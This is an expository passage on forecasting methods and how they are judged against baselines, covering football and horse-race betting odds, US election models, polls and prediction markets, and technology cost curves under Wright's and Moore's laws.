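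Modellers can add the feedback by making β fall as deaths rise, but then they have to estimate how strongly people react. The strength of that reaction also changes as people tire of restrictions, get vaccinated or face a milder variant, much like the economic relationships in the Lucas critique. By the end of 2021 the United States had gone through about five national waves of COVID-19, so modellers had about five examples of the public's reaction, each under different conditions.

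## Sports: statistical models against betting odds

Sports forecasters can measure their models against betting odds, a market baseline that epidemic forecasters lack. People bet large sums on football (soccer) matches and horse races, and the odds amount to a forecast that anyone can read without knowing the sport. Sport also offers far more test cases than economics, since leagues play thousands of similar matches a year, each with a clear result.

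### Turning odds into probabilities

Decimal odds are the payout per dollar staked, including the stake. At odds of 2.00, a winning $10 bet returns $20, so the bettor breaks even if the bet wins half the time. This break-even probability is the inverse of the odds, 1/2.00.

Suppose that a bookmaker offers 2.00 on a home win, 3.50 on a draw and 4.00 on an away win. The inverses are 0.500, 0.286 and 0.250, which sum to 1.036. True probabilities sum to 1, so the extra 0.036 is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each inverse by the total gives probabilities of about 48%, 28% and 24%. In symbols, for odds o₁, o₂ and o₃,

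pⱼ = (1/oⱼ) / (1/o₁ + 1/o₂ + 1/o₃)

Margins vary, and *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports a margin of only about 1% on the prediction market Polymarket for the 2026 World Cup.

Rescaling the inverse odds to sum to 1 takes the same proportion off every outcome, but bookmakers' margins often weigh more heavily on unlikely ones. This favourite-longshot bias is well documented in horse racing and less consistent in football. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, 2017) compared the average odds of up to 32 bookmakers with the results of 479,440 football matches in 818 leagues. Its fitted lines imply that an away team at average odds of 10 won about 6.4% of the time, so a $1 bet lost 36 cents on average. A home favourite at 1.43 won about 67% of the time, and the same bet lost less than 5 cents. If the three inverse odds for a match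 sum to 1.10, rescaling puts the outsider's chance at 9.1%, still well above 6.4%.

Bookmakers adjust their odds until the match starts, in response to bets, injuries and announced line-ups. The final odds, called closing odds, reflect the most information and are therefore the hardest baseline to beat. Kaunitz and colleagues found that closing odds, apart from the bookmakers' margin, matched the frequency of actual results almost exactly across the whole range of probabilities. A model that beats only the odds from several days earlier may do so just because it uses later news.

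### Ratings, goals and players

The simplest widely used model is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. Each team has one number, and the expected result of a match depends on the difference between the two teams' numbers:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

After the match, team 1's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and E is the team's expected score. If a team rated 1600 meets one rated 1500, its E is 0.64. With K = 20, it gains 7.2 points by winning and loses 12.8 by losing. As *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) explains, a large K makes ratings jump around after every match, and a small one makes them slow to reflect a team's improvement. Choosing the weight on the latest quarter in an inflation forecast involves the same trade-off.

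Elo ratings contain no account of how a team wins. Goal models go one step closer to the cause by forecasting how many goals each side will score. The usual form, which the statistician Michael Maher applied to English football in 1982, sets

home team's expected goals λ = home attack × away defence × home advantage

away team's expected goals μ = away attack × home defence

and treats each side's goals as an independent draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. Adding up the probabilities of all the scores with a home win gives the probability of a home win, and likewise for draws and away wins.

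Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles refined this model in 1997 by giving recent matches more weight and adjusting the probabilities of the four lowest scores. Real matches end 0–0 or 1–1 more often than they would if the two teams scored independently. The adjustment multiplies the probability of 0–0 by 1 − λμρ, of 1–1 by 1 − ρ, of 1–0 by 1 + μρ and of 0–1 by 1 + λρ, where ρ is a small negative number estimated from past matches.

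*The Open International Soccer Database for Machine Learning*, by Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues, describes a database that can illustrate both versions. Home teams in it average 1.48 goals and away teams 1.11. The first two rows below show, in percentages, what the models imply for a match between two average teams, and the third shows what happened.

| | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
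| Independent goals | 45.7 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| With the Dixon-Coles correction, ρ = −0.05 | 45.1 | 27.1 | 27.8 |
| Actual results, 216,743 matches | 45.4 | 27.1 | 27.5 |

The value of ρ here was chosen to fit, and real leagues mix strong and weak teams, so the close match is partly luck. It still shows that the model is roughly right and that the correction is small. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) found that, given the same expected goals, the correction improved (lowered) the log score by 0.00026, or less than 0.05%, on 311,166 club matches. Estimating λ and μ well matters far more than the shape of the distribution around them.

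Machine-learning models add inputs such as shots, passes or the players on the field. *Predicting match outcomes in association football using team ratings and player ratings* (Arntzen and Hvattum, 2021) compares Elo ratings with plus-minus ratings, which are based on how the score changes while each player is on the pitch. A forecast built from player ratings can change when a team's best striker is missing from the line-up, while the team's Elo rating changes only after a match.

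### Can a model beat the base rate?

In football, the base rates are the shares of past matches that ended in a home win, a draw and an away win. Two public competitions tested whether models could improve on these base rates. In 2017 the organizers released the database above, which contains only dates, teams and scores, and asked for forecasts of 206 upcoming matches. In 2023 they repeated this with 302,691 past matches and 714 future ones.

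Both competitions used the ranked probability score (RPS), a relative of the Brier score that takes account of the order of the results. With three outcomes it simplifies to

RPS = ½[(p_home − o_home)² + (p_away − o_away)²]

where o is 1 if that result happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. The forecast of 48%, 28% and 24% from the earlier example scores 0.16 if the home team wins and 0.40 if the away team does.

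The table's 2017 scores come from Dubitzky and colleagues, and its 2023 scores come from *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models* (Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky, 2024). The organizers entered their own models in both years, outside the competition.

| Forecast | 2017 (206 matches) | 2023 (714 matches) |
|---|---|---|
| Average betting odds | not entered | 0.2063 |
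| Organizers' best model submitted in time | 0.2054 | 0.2117 |
| Each team's record in the current season | not entered | 0.2199 |
| League base rates, all seasons | 0.2255 | 0.2238 |
| Worst entry | 0.4515 | 0.2689 |

A good model clearly beats the base rate, but its skill is small, about 0.09 in 2017 and 0.05 in 2023. Even the betting odds had a skill of only 0.08. Most of the remaining error is probably noise. Berrar and colleagues note that a typical match has 20 to 30 shots, that only 10% to 15% of them become goals, and that about two-thirds of matches end in a draw or a one-goal win. A single deflected shot can therefore change the result.

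Many models failed even this easier test. In 2017, 5 of the 11 submissions scored worse than the league base rates. In 2023, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats every input as independent evidence, finished last when it used 18 overlapping measures of team performance. Its best version with only three of those measures scored 0.2155. Yeung and colleagues' more elaborate entry in *Evaluating Soccer Match Prediction Models* scored 0.2195, almost the same score as a forecast based on each team's record for the season.

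The organizers' best timely model in 2023 was close to a base rate. For each match, it found the past matches in that league whose teams had the most similar recent records (154 matches for the English Premier League) and used the frequencies of their results as its forecast. On average across the leagues, forecasts were best when these records covered each team's last 40 matches, which is more than a full season. Averaging over a long period removes a lot of noise, and teams seem to change slowly enough for older results to stay useful.

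### Can a model beat the odds?

In the 2023 competition, the odds improved on the base rates by 0.0175. The organizers' model, which used only old scores, improved on the base rates by 0.0121, about 70% as much. None of the 27 other forecasts in the ranking matched the odds.

Earlier tests gave the same result with richer models. *Odd-setters as forecasters* (Forrest, Goddard and Simmons, 2005) compared bookmakers' odds on nearly 10,000 English matches with a statistical model that included many variables relevant to match results. The model did not beat the odds, and the odds became more accurate over the five years studied. Forrest and colleagues note that competition between bookmakers was increasing at the time, so inaccurate odds cost them more. They present the model's failure to beat the odds as a challenge to the usual finding that statistical models forecast better than human experts.

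Hvattum and Arntzen (2010), in *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football*, used a regression on Elo rating differences to estimate the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, and compared its forecasts with those of six other methods. The Elo forecasts were more accurate than the others based on past results, but less accurate than the betting odds.

The odds lost one contest because of how the organizers turned them into forecasts. The 2023 competition also asked for exact scores and judged them by squared error. The organizers' odds-based entry picked the score with the lowest odds, meaning the most likely one, and came 14th of 26, behind a rule that predicted the same average score for every match in a league. Squared error favors forecasts near the expected score, which can differ from the most likely score. For a team expected to score 1.7 goals,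 the most likely number is 1, but a forecast of 2 has a smaller expected squared error (1.79 against 2.19). The organizers could have made a better entry with the odds on every possible score, but they had collected only the lowest.

### The 2026 World Cup

National teams play far fewer matches than clubs, which makes them harder to model and can make forecasts sensitive to the choice of method. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) forecast the tournament from the teams' past Elo ratings with two versions of the same statistical method. One version gave Bosnia and Herzegovina a 50% chance of beating Qatar, and the other gave 35%.

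*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four AI systems on all 104 matches. About 24 hours before each match, the systems searched the web, gave probabilities for the three results and could place a virtual bet of up to $100. The Brier scores here add up the squared errors for all three results, so a forecast of one-third for each scores 0.667.

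| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Return on bets | Share of bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting odds | 0.4688 | 0.807 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | −18.1% | 58% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 0.803 | +10.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | +3.7% | 14% |

The odds had the best Brier score, but Grok and Claude were slightly ahead on the log score. Neither lead means much. The odds' Brier lead over Claude adds up to less than 0.2 over the whole tournament, and a different result in one or two matches could have reversed it.

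The systems also mostly repeated the market's forecast with small changes, so they were not really independent of it. Claude mentioned the betting market in every forecast and GPT-5.5 in 92% of its forecasts, and all four systems' probabilities correlated with those from the odds at 0.97 or more. For the knockout matches, Ding and colleagues scored the systems against opening odds, so the systems may have seen later and more accurate odds.

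Bets against the favourite lost money for three of the four AI systems, and Grok's profit on them came from only five bets. Claude, which bet against the favourite most often, was the only system to lose money overall. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have made a profit of about 10%, but this was probably luck, because favourites won unusually often in this tournament. Those whose odds implied a chance of around 62% won 78% of the time.

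### Why the price is hard to beat

Dixon and Coles published their model, so any bookmaker can use it. If a bookmaker ignored it, bettors who used it would win money until the odds changed. Either way, the odds come to reflect the model's forecasts, along with those of other models and whatever bettors know about injuries or tactics. Engel and West made the same argument about exchange rates. A new model can beat the odds only if it uses information that the market lacks or processes the same information better.

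Being more accurate than the odds is also not enough to make money, because the bettor has to overcome the bookmaker's margin. In the example with odds of 2.00, 3.50 and 4.00, the market's estimate for a home win is 48.3%, but a bet on it is profitable on average only if the true chance is above 50%. A model that correctly puts the chance at 49.5% is more accurate than the market, but a bet on the home win would still lose money on average. Kaunitz and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found no published strategy that had consistently beaten the football betting market over several years and leagues.

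### Adding a model to the price

The gambler William Benter reported in 1994 that he had made significant profits over five years of betting on horse races with a computer model. In the pool betting he used, the track keeps a percentage of all stakes and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. Each horse's share of the money bet is therefore the public's estimate of its chance of winning.

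Benter's method had two stages. First, he estimated each horse's chance from its characteristics, such as recent finishes and the weight it carried, without using the odds:

fᵢ = exp(Σₖ bₖxᵢₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Σₖ bₖxⱼₖ)

Here xᵢₖ is the value of characteristic k for horse i, bₖ is its estimated weight, and the sum over j covers all the horses in the race. Then he combined this estimate with the public's:

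cᵢ = exp(α ln fᵢ + β ln πᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α ln fⱼ + β ln πⱼ)

He estimated α and β on races that he had not used to fit the first stage. If the public already knew everything in the model, α would be near zero. An α clearly above zero means the model adds information beyond the price, even if the model alone is less accurate than the price.

The second stage matters because when the model rates a horse much higher than the public does, the model has often overrated it. The public may know something about the horse that the model leaves out. Suppose the model gives three horses chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, the public gives them 25%, 45% and 30%, and α and β are both 0.5. The combined chance of the first horse is 32%. If the track keeps 17% of the stakes, a winning bet on that horse pays 0.83/0.25 = 3.32 times the stake. The expected profit is 33% using the model's estimate alone, but 6% using the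 combined estimate. The bet is still worth making, but anyone who sized it by the model's estimate would bet far too much.

### Profit without a model of the sport

Kaunitz and colleagues made no attempt to forecast football at all. They assumed that the average odds were right and looked for single bookmakers who offered much more than the average. A bookmaker may do this to attract customers, or to balance its bets when too many people have backed the other side. Their rule was to bet whenever

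highest odds on offer > 1 / (1/average odds − 0.05)

If the average odds on a result are 2.50, the inverse is 0.40 and the threshold is 1/0.35, or about 2.86, so odds of 3.00 from a bookmaker would trigger a bet.

| Test | Bets | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Closing odds, 2005–2015, simulated | 56,435 | 3.5% |
| Odds one to five hours before the match, 2015–16, simulated | 6,994 | 9.9% |
| Bets recorded live without money, then $50 bets with real money, 2016 | 672 | 6.2% |

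In the first simulation, random bets at the highest odds on offer lost 3.3%, so the rule made a real difference. But Kaunitz and colleagues chose the 0.05 after trying a range of values on past data, which inflates the simulated returns. The live test is the cleanest evidence but the weakest statistically, since random betting would have done as well about once in 11 tries. Odds also moved quickly, and about 30% of those their system displayed had already changed on the bookmaker's site.

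A few months after Kaunitz and colleagues began betting real money, the bookmakers started limiting their accounts, in one case to a stake of $1.25, and the researchers gave up. An outlying price can survive even when people know how to exploit it, because the bookmaker can refuse the bets that would otherwise correct it. The restrictions matter much less to someone who only wants a forecast, because the average odds are public.

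## Elections: economic models, polls and prediction markets

Forecasters of US presidential elections mainly use one of three methods: modeling the economic and political conditions that sway voters, averaging the opinion polls, or reading the price on a prediction market. Each method has beaten the others in some years, but the elections come only once every four years, so there have been too few to rank the methods.

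### Forecasting from conditions

The first kind of model, which political scientists call "fundamentals-based", assumes that voters reward or punish the president's party for how the country is doing. The economist Ray Fair has used such a model since the 1980 election. Fair explains in *Vote Equations* that it predicts the two-party vote share (each party's share of the votes cast for Democrats and Republicans) from three economic variables: growth in the election year, the number of quarters of strong growth during the term, and inflation. According to PollyVote's *Fair’s presidential vote equation*, the model also assumes that incumbents have an advantage, that voters favour change after two terms, and that Republicans have a slight edge. Douglas Hibbs's "Bread and Peace" model uses only the growth of real income per person over the term and the number of American military deaths in foreign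 wars.

The political scientist Alan Abramowitz's "Time for Change" model is simple enough to write out. In the version he published for 2012, the president's party receives

vote share = 47.3 + 0.107 × (net approval) + 0.541 × (growth) + 4.4 × (first term)

Net approval is the president's approval rating minus the disapproval rating in a poll at the end of June. Growth is the annualized growth of real output in the second quarter. The last variable is 1 if a first-term president is running again and 0 if not. With net approval of +4 and growth of 2%, the model predicts 53.2% for a first-term president and 48.8% for another candidate from the president's party.

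Abramowitz estimated those four numbers from the 16 presidential elections between 1948 and 2008. By the approximation kσ²/n, estimating them raises the forecast's error variance about 25% above the variance of the unavoidable noise. Dawes cited a rule of 15 to 20 cases per predictor, which for three predictors would require 45 to 60 elections, or roughly 200 years. Fair goes back to 1916 for more data, but that includes voters from before polling, television and the modern party coalitions.

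### Against an even split

The simplest baseline gives each party 50% of the two-party vote. Another repeats the Democratic share from the previous election. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) gives the errors of the average conditions-based forecast for each election from 1992 and of the best-known poll-based forecasts from 2008. The table compares these with the errors of the two baselines, calculated from the official results. The figures are average misses in percentage points of the two-party vote.

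| Elections | Even split | Previous result | Conditions-based models, averaged | Poll-based forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2004 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 | |
| 2008–2020 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

In the first four elections, the conditions-based models did worse than a forecast of an even split. Their largest miss was 5.0 points in 2000, when most of them expected Al Gore to win comfortably. The forecaster Nate Silver criticised this record in 2012. In a passage quoted in The American Prospect, he said the models' forecasts over 16 years had no relationship with how well the incumbent candidate did, although some modellers claimed to explain as much as 90% of the results.

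The models did much better in the next four elections, and in 2016 and 2020 their average was closer to the result than the poll-based forecasts were. That comparison slightly favors the models because it compares an average of about ten of them, whose errors partly cancel, with single poll-based forecasts. Some of the models also use polls. Abramowitz's, for example, includes presidential approval.

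Fair's final forecast for 2024 gave the Democrats 49.5% of the two-party vote, and they received 49.3%. A forecast of an even split would have missed by 0.7 points. His first forecast, made two years earlier, was 48.2%, and it required him to forecast the economy too. The two-variable regression in *The Political Economy Model* forecast 48%.

### How uncertain these models should be

Fair puts the standard error of his equation at about 3 points. A 95% range around his 2024 forecast therefore runs from about 43.5% to 55.5%, which includes the Democratic share in every presidential election since 1988. His forecast was accurate, but the range was wide enough to include a comfortable win for either side.

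Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argue that most conditions-based forecasts overstate how well past elections can predict the next one. They name three sources of uncertainty that modellers usually leave out: error in the estimated coefficients, the choice of variables, and the conversion of the popular vote into Electoral College votes, which decide the presidency.

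The effect of estimation error is easy to calculate. Suppose a regression with four coefficients, fitted to 16 elections, has a noise standard deviation of 2 points and forecasts 52% for the president's party. A modeller who ignores estimation error would give a 95% range of ±3.9 points and an 84% chance of winning the popular vote. Allowing for estimation error widens the range to ±4.9 points and lowers the chance to about 80%.

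The choice of variables probably matters more, because a modeller with 16 results and dozens of plausible economic measures can find many equations that fit. The Electoral College adds a separate risk. In 2016 Abramowitz's model predicted that Donald Trump would win 51.4% of the two-party vote. He became president with 48.9%, so the forecast was right about the winner but wrong about the vote share, which the model was built to predict.

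### What a poll average can remove

A poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 1.6 points on a candidate's share. Averaging 20 such polls cuts this to 0.35 points, but only if their errors are independent. Past polls have missed by about twice as much as their sample sizes implied, because pollsters miss similar people and make similar guesses about who will vote. The review *Forecasting* describes a famous case from 1936, when the magazine *Literary Digest* collected nearly 2.5 million responses and got the presidential election wrong, while George Gallup got it right with a much smaller representative sample.

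Poll aggregators therefore adjust the polls before averaging them. FiftyPlusOne, a polling site where the data journalist G. Elliott Morris builds the forecasts, gives older polls less weight, shifts polls paid for by campaigns about 2 points towards the other side, and corrects for each polling firm's usual lean. It corrects less of the lean when a firm has published few polls, because the apparent lean may be noise. With n polls, it corrects n/(n + 5) of the lean, which is half at five polls and about 91% at 50.

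None of this removes an error that all the polls share. Before the 2016 election, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017), FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance, The New York Times 91%, The Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. All four used much the same polls and differed mainly in how likely they thought it was that polls in many states would be wrong in the same direction, which is what happened.

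### From months ahead to the last day

In *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman distinguishes current polls, polls just before the election, and the result. Treating a current poll average as a forecast assumes that all three will match, but campaigns move opinion and even the last polls can be wrong.

Early polls miss the result partly because voters have not yet taken the economy into account. In a 2014 article for a London School of Economics blog, Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found that other influences dominate at the start of a campaign and that the economy matters more as the vote approaches. A conditions-based model can therefore anticipate some of the movement in the polls. By the last week, most of that movement has happened, so the model adds much less.

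If the two methods make independent errors, the best combination weights each by the inverse of its error variance. With sₚ for the typical error of the polls and s꜀ for that of the conditions-based model, the weight on the polls is

w = (1/sₚ²) / (1/sₚ² + 1/s꜀²)

Here the conditions-based model has an error of 3 points, like Fair's, and the poll errors are invented.

| Time | Poll error (points) | Weight on polls | Weight on conditions | Error of the combination (points) |
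|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | 6 | 20% | 80% | 2.7 |
| Late summer | 3 | 50% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Last days | 1.5 | 80% | 20% | 1.3 |

FiftyPlusOne's model similarly combines separate forecasts from polls, from conditions and from experts' ratings of each race, with weights based on how much each has erred in past elections. It also adjusts the polls, because in midterm elections, held halfway through a president's term, the president's party has almost always lost ground between the summer and the vote. At the end of July 2026 this adjustment added 1.7 points to the Democrats' lead, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

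Conditions also remain useful in races without polls. Most of the 435 districts of the House of Representatives never have a public poll, so even on the last day a forecaster has to rely mainly on how the district voted before, who the incumbent is and how the national vote is moving.

### Are markets better than polls?

If a prediction market contract trades at 60 cents and pays $1 if a candidate wins, its price implies that the candidate has about a 60% chance of winning. The University of Iowa has run a small academic prediction market since 1988 that also trades contracts on vote shares. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz (2008) compared its vote-share prices with 964 polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, and it significantly outperformed the polls in every election more than 100 days before the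 vote.

Erikson and Wlezien (2008) replied that the comparison was unfair. Market prices forecast election day, but polls describe the day on which people answered, and early leads usually shrink. A fair test has to turn the poll into a forecast first, for example with

expected share = 50 + b × (poll share − 50)

where past elections show how small b should be at each stage of the campaign. Suppose a candidate has 58% in a June poll, b is 0.5 at that point, and the market price is 55. If the candidate ends with 54%, the raw poll missed by 4 points and the market by 1, but the adjusted poll was exactly right. With leads discounted in this way, Erikson and Wlezien found that polls forecast better than the market's vote-share prices. Chances of winning calculated from polls also beat prices in the market on the winner, where traders expected campaigns to change more than they usually did.

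Their objection is convincing, because a raw June poll is a persistence forecast, which assumes that voters won't change their minds, and a weak baseline. But it does not show that markets are worse in general. The Iowa market was small and limited how much each trader could invest, and both studies rest on the same five elections, however many polls they contain.

### Billions of dollars in 2024

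Prediction markets had become far larger by 2024. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counts $8.5 billion traded on the 2024 elections in the two main markets, $8.0 billion of it on the presidential race. *A Simple Presidential Election Model, Using Three Economic Variables* reports that shortly before the vote the markets gave Trump about a 60% chance, while Silver's model was close to 50%. A few large bettors had been buying Trump contracts, and some observers suspected manipulation.

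Trump won, so the market had the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.25. He also won the popular vote, but FiveThirtyEight's model did better than the markets on that question. It gave him about a 30% chance and the markets about 25%, for scores of 0.49 and 0.56. These popular-vote figures come from Morris, who built the model. Which side forecast 2024 better therefore depends on the question being scored.

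### The 2026 midterms

The president's party has usually lost midterms, which gives forecasters a base rate. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, notes that since 1954 the Democrats have won the House in nine of the ten midterms under a Republican president, all except 2002. That implies a 90% chance for 2026. But the Democrats won every House election from 1954 to 1992, whoever was president, so most of those nine wins are weak evidence about midterms. Since then, they have won two of the three midterms under a Republican president, which implies a 67% chance.

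Past midterms also suggest how many seats would change hands. The president's party lost about 25 House seats on average in the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022. The Democrats won 215 seats in 2024.

| Forecast | Democratic House seats |
|---|---|
| Same as in 2024 | 215 |
| Average midterm loss for the president's party | 240 |
| FiftyPlusOne, August (median and range) | 230 (211–253) |
| Brookings, September | 240–245 |
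| Result, as projected two days after the vote | 255–260 |

The average midterm loss was closer to the result than FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast*, whose range did not include the result. The average's accuracy was partly luck, because it didn't account for the new district maps Republicans had drawn since 2024. An estimate Fisher cites suggests the Democrats could have lost 12 seats because of these maps. Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) also used past midterms, along with polls and the president's low approval rating, and came about as close as the average.

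By election day the forecasters had far more information. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists the final chances each forecaster gave the Democrats of winning each chamber, and the Democrats won both.

| Forecaster | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (Nate Silver) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
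| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| Base rate since 1954 | 90% | |
| VoteHub | 89% | not listed |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | not listed |

Two statistical models did better than both markets, and a base rate that uses no polls did better than two other models on the House. But these rankings only show which forecasts gave Democrats the highest chance of winning. If Democrats had narrowly missed the Senate majority, the Senate ranking would have been reversed. Morris and Marriner (2026), in *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*, warned that this could easily happen. Democrats led in seven Republican-held seats, but a polling error like the one in 2020 or 2024 would have erased four of those leads and left them one seat short of a majority.

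Morris also reports that his forecast of who would control Congress beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from the start of August, but these daily comparisons all concern the same two outcomes. His model gave the Democrats a higher chance than the market did throughout that period, and the Democrats won.

Individual races give a broader test. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than statistical forecasts for most of the campaign but did better near the end, as forecasts and polls became stale. Morris (2026), summarizing the same analysis in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, also reports that markets led on individual races only in the final days. Traders can react within minutes to news that no pollster has had time to measure. Earlier in the campaign, they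 seem to have relied on the polls. Yglesias (2026) argued in September, in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, that the markets were mostly agreeing with the polls and adding little.

Kalshi and Polymarket each announced that their favourites had won 98% of races, but most of those races were never in doubt. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) reports an analysis in which Kalshi's favourites won 99% of the 344 races without public polls but 89% of the 210 with polls.

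The markets' best-known failures are also weak evidence of how accurate they are. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that candidates with chances of up to 90% had lost in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin that year. If markets are well calibrated, about one in ten of their 90% favourites should lose. Three losses among five such favourites would be strong evidence of poor calibration, but three among fifty would be unsurprising, so judging the markets also requires counting the favourites that won.

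### How many elections would settle it?

Suppose that a candidate's true chance of winning is 75% in every election. One forecaster always says 75% and a rival always says 60%. On the log score, the better forecaster gains ln(0.75/0.60) = 0.223 when the favourite wins and loses ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.470 when the favourite loses. The average gain per election is

0.75 × 0.223 − 0.25 × 0.470 = 0.050

and its standard deviation is 0.300. After n elections, the average lead has a standard error of 0.300/√n. For the expected lead of 0.050 to equal two standard errors, n has to be (2 × 0.300/0.050)², which comes to about 145 elections without rounding. That would take 580 years, and the United States has held only 60 presidential elections so far. Even after 145 elections, there is about an even chance that the actual lead will fall short of two standard errors. The Brier score gives a similar answer,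 133.

Using vote shares helps because they distinguish a narrow win from a landslide. If results vary around the expected share with a standard deviation of 3 points, a 75% chance of winning corresponds to an expected share of 52.0% and a 60% chance to 50.8%. Comparing how close the forecasters came to the actual share would then take about 90 elections to tell them apart, instead of 145.

| Rival always says | Elections needed, winners only | Elections needed, vote shares |
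|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53 | 35 |
| 60% | 145 | 90 |
| 70% | about 1,250 | about 710 |

The number needed rises steeply as the forecasters become more alike, and serious forecasters usually are alike.

### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

Each presidential election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia. *State-Level Forecasts for the 2024 US Presidential Election* fits its model on all of them since 1980, which makes 561 results up to 2020. But those results come from only 11 elections, and when a forecast is wrong in Wisconsin it is usually wrong in the same direction in Michigan. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy over T elections with N states each, where σ² is the variance of a single result and ρ is the correlation between errors in two states:

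variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks only the first term. With ρ = 0.5, 51 results from one election carry as much information as about two independent ones, so the 561 results are equivalent to about 22 independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, they are equivalent to about 51.

Most states are also easy to predict. Enns, Colner and colleagues, in *Understanding Biden's Exit and the 2024 Election*, forecast from presidential approval and state economies, using data from more than 100 days before the vote. They calculate that their model would have predicted the right winner in 95% of states since 2000. A rule that every state votes for the same party as last time would have been right in 88% of cases from 2000 to 2020. The model seems to improve on the rule, particularly in 2020, when it missed only Georgia and the rule would have missed five states, but its lead comes from the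 few states that change sides.

Grimmer and colleagues tested how much state results help distinguish between forecasts by simulating thousands of years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model. The model is exactly right in that simulation, so it should eventually score better than any rival. It took 21 elections, or 84 years, to separate it reliably from The Economist's 2020 forecast using state-level Brier scores, and 1,000 elections were not enough using the average error in Electoral College votes. The simulation also assumes that politics never changes, which makes the task easier than in reality. Better state forecasts also don't guarantee a better national one, because a forecaster can do well in dozens of safe states and badly in the few that decide the election.

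Election track records therefore cannot show small differences in skill, but they can quickly expose gross overconfidence. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28% chance of winning in 2016 and the Princeton Election Consortium gave him 1%, so his win was 28 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast. That one result was strong evidence against the 1% forecast, although it could not show whether 28% was better than 35%. The same arithmetic applies to any forecaster of rare events. If the events come once every few years, or in groups that share a cause, a long list of forecasts can contain very few independent tests.

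## Technology: extending past trends against detailed cost models

Technology forecasters have more evidence than election forecasters, because dozens of products have cost records that run for decades, and many of those records follow a similar path. A forecaster can extend that path or model what sets the cost, such as materials, factory size, subsidies and competing products. Researchers have compared the two approaches most thoroughly in energy, where governments use cost forecasts to plan decades ahead.

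### Two rules for falling costs

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady pace. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for a more general rule, that the cost of a technology falls at a constant rate over time:

cost in year t = C₀ × e^(−μt)

Here C₀ is the starting cost and μ is the rate of improvement. With μ = 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves every seven years.

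The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed another rule in 1936, based on the cost of building aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative output (everything made so far) doubles:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative output, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so when w = 0.32, the cost falls 20% per doubling. Forecasters call this percentage the learning rate.

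Moore's law extrapolates a trend on a logarithmic scale without including causes. Wright's law adds one causal idea, that people learn by making things, so governments could lower a technology's cost by buying more of it. That idea may be only partly right, since a product that gets cheaper for other reasons also sells more. Forecasting with Wright's law also requires a forecast of output.

### Sixty-two technologies

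Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual data on each. In backtests, Wright's law was the most accurate and Moore's law was slightly less accurate. The choice of rule mattered little, because errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

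Devendra Sahal had proposed an explanation for this near tie decades earlier. If cumulative output grows exponentially, as e^(gt), Wright's law turns into Moore's law with μ = w × g. Output did grow roughly exponentially for almost all 62 technologies, so the two rules made almost the same forecasts. Solar energy output, for example, grew by 44% a year for 30 years while its cost fell by roughly 10% a year, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022). Under Wright's law, those figures imply a learning rate of about 18%.

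*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between the rules adds little confidence.

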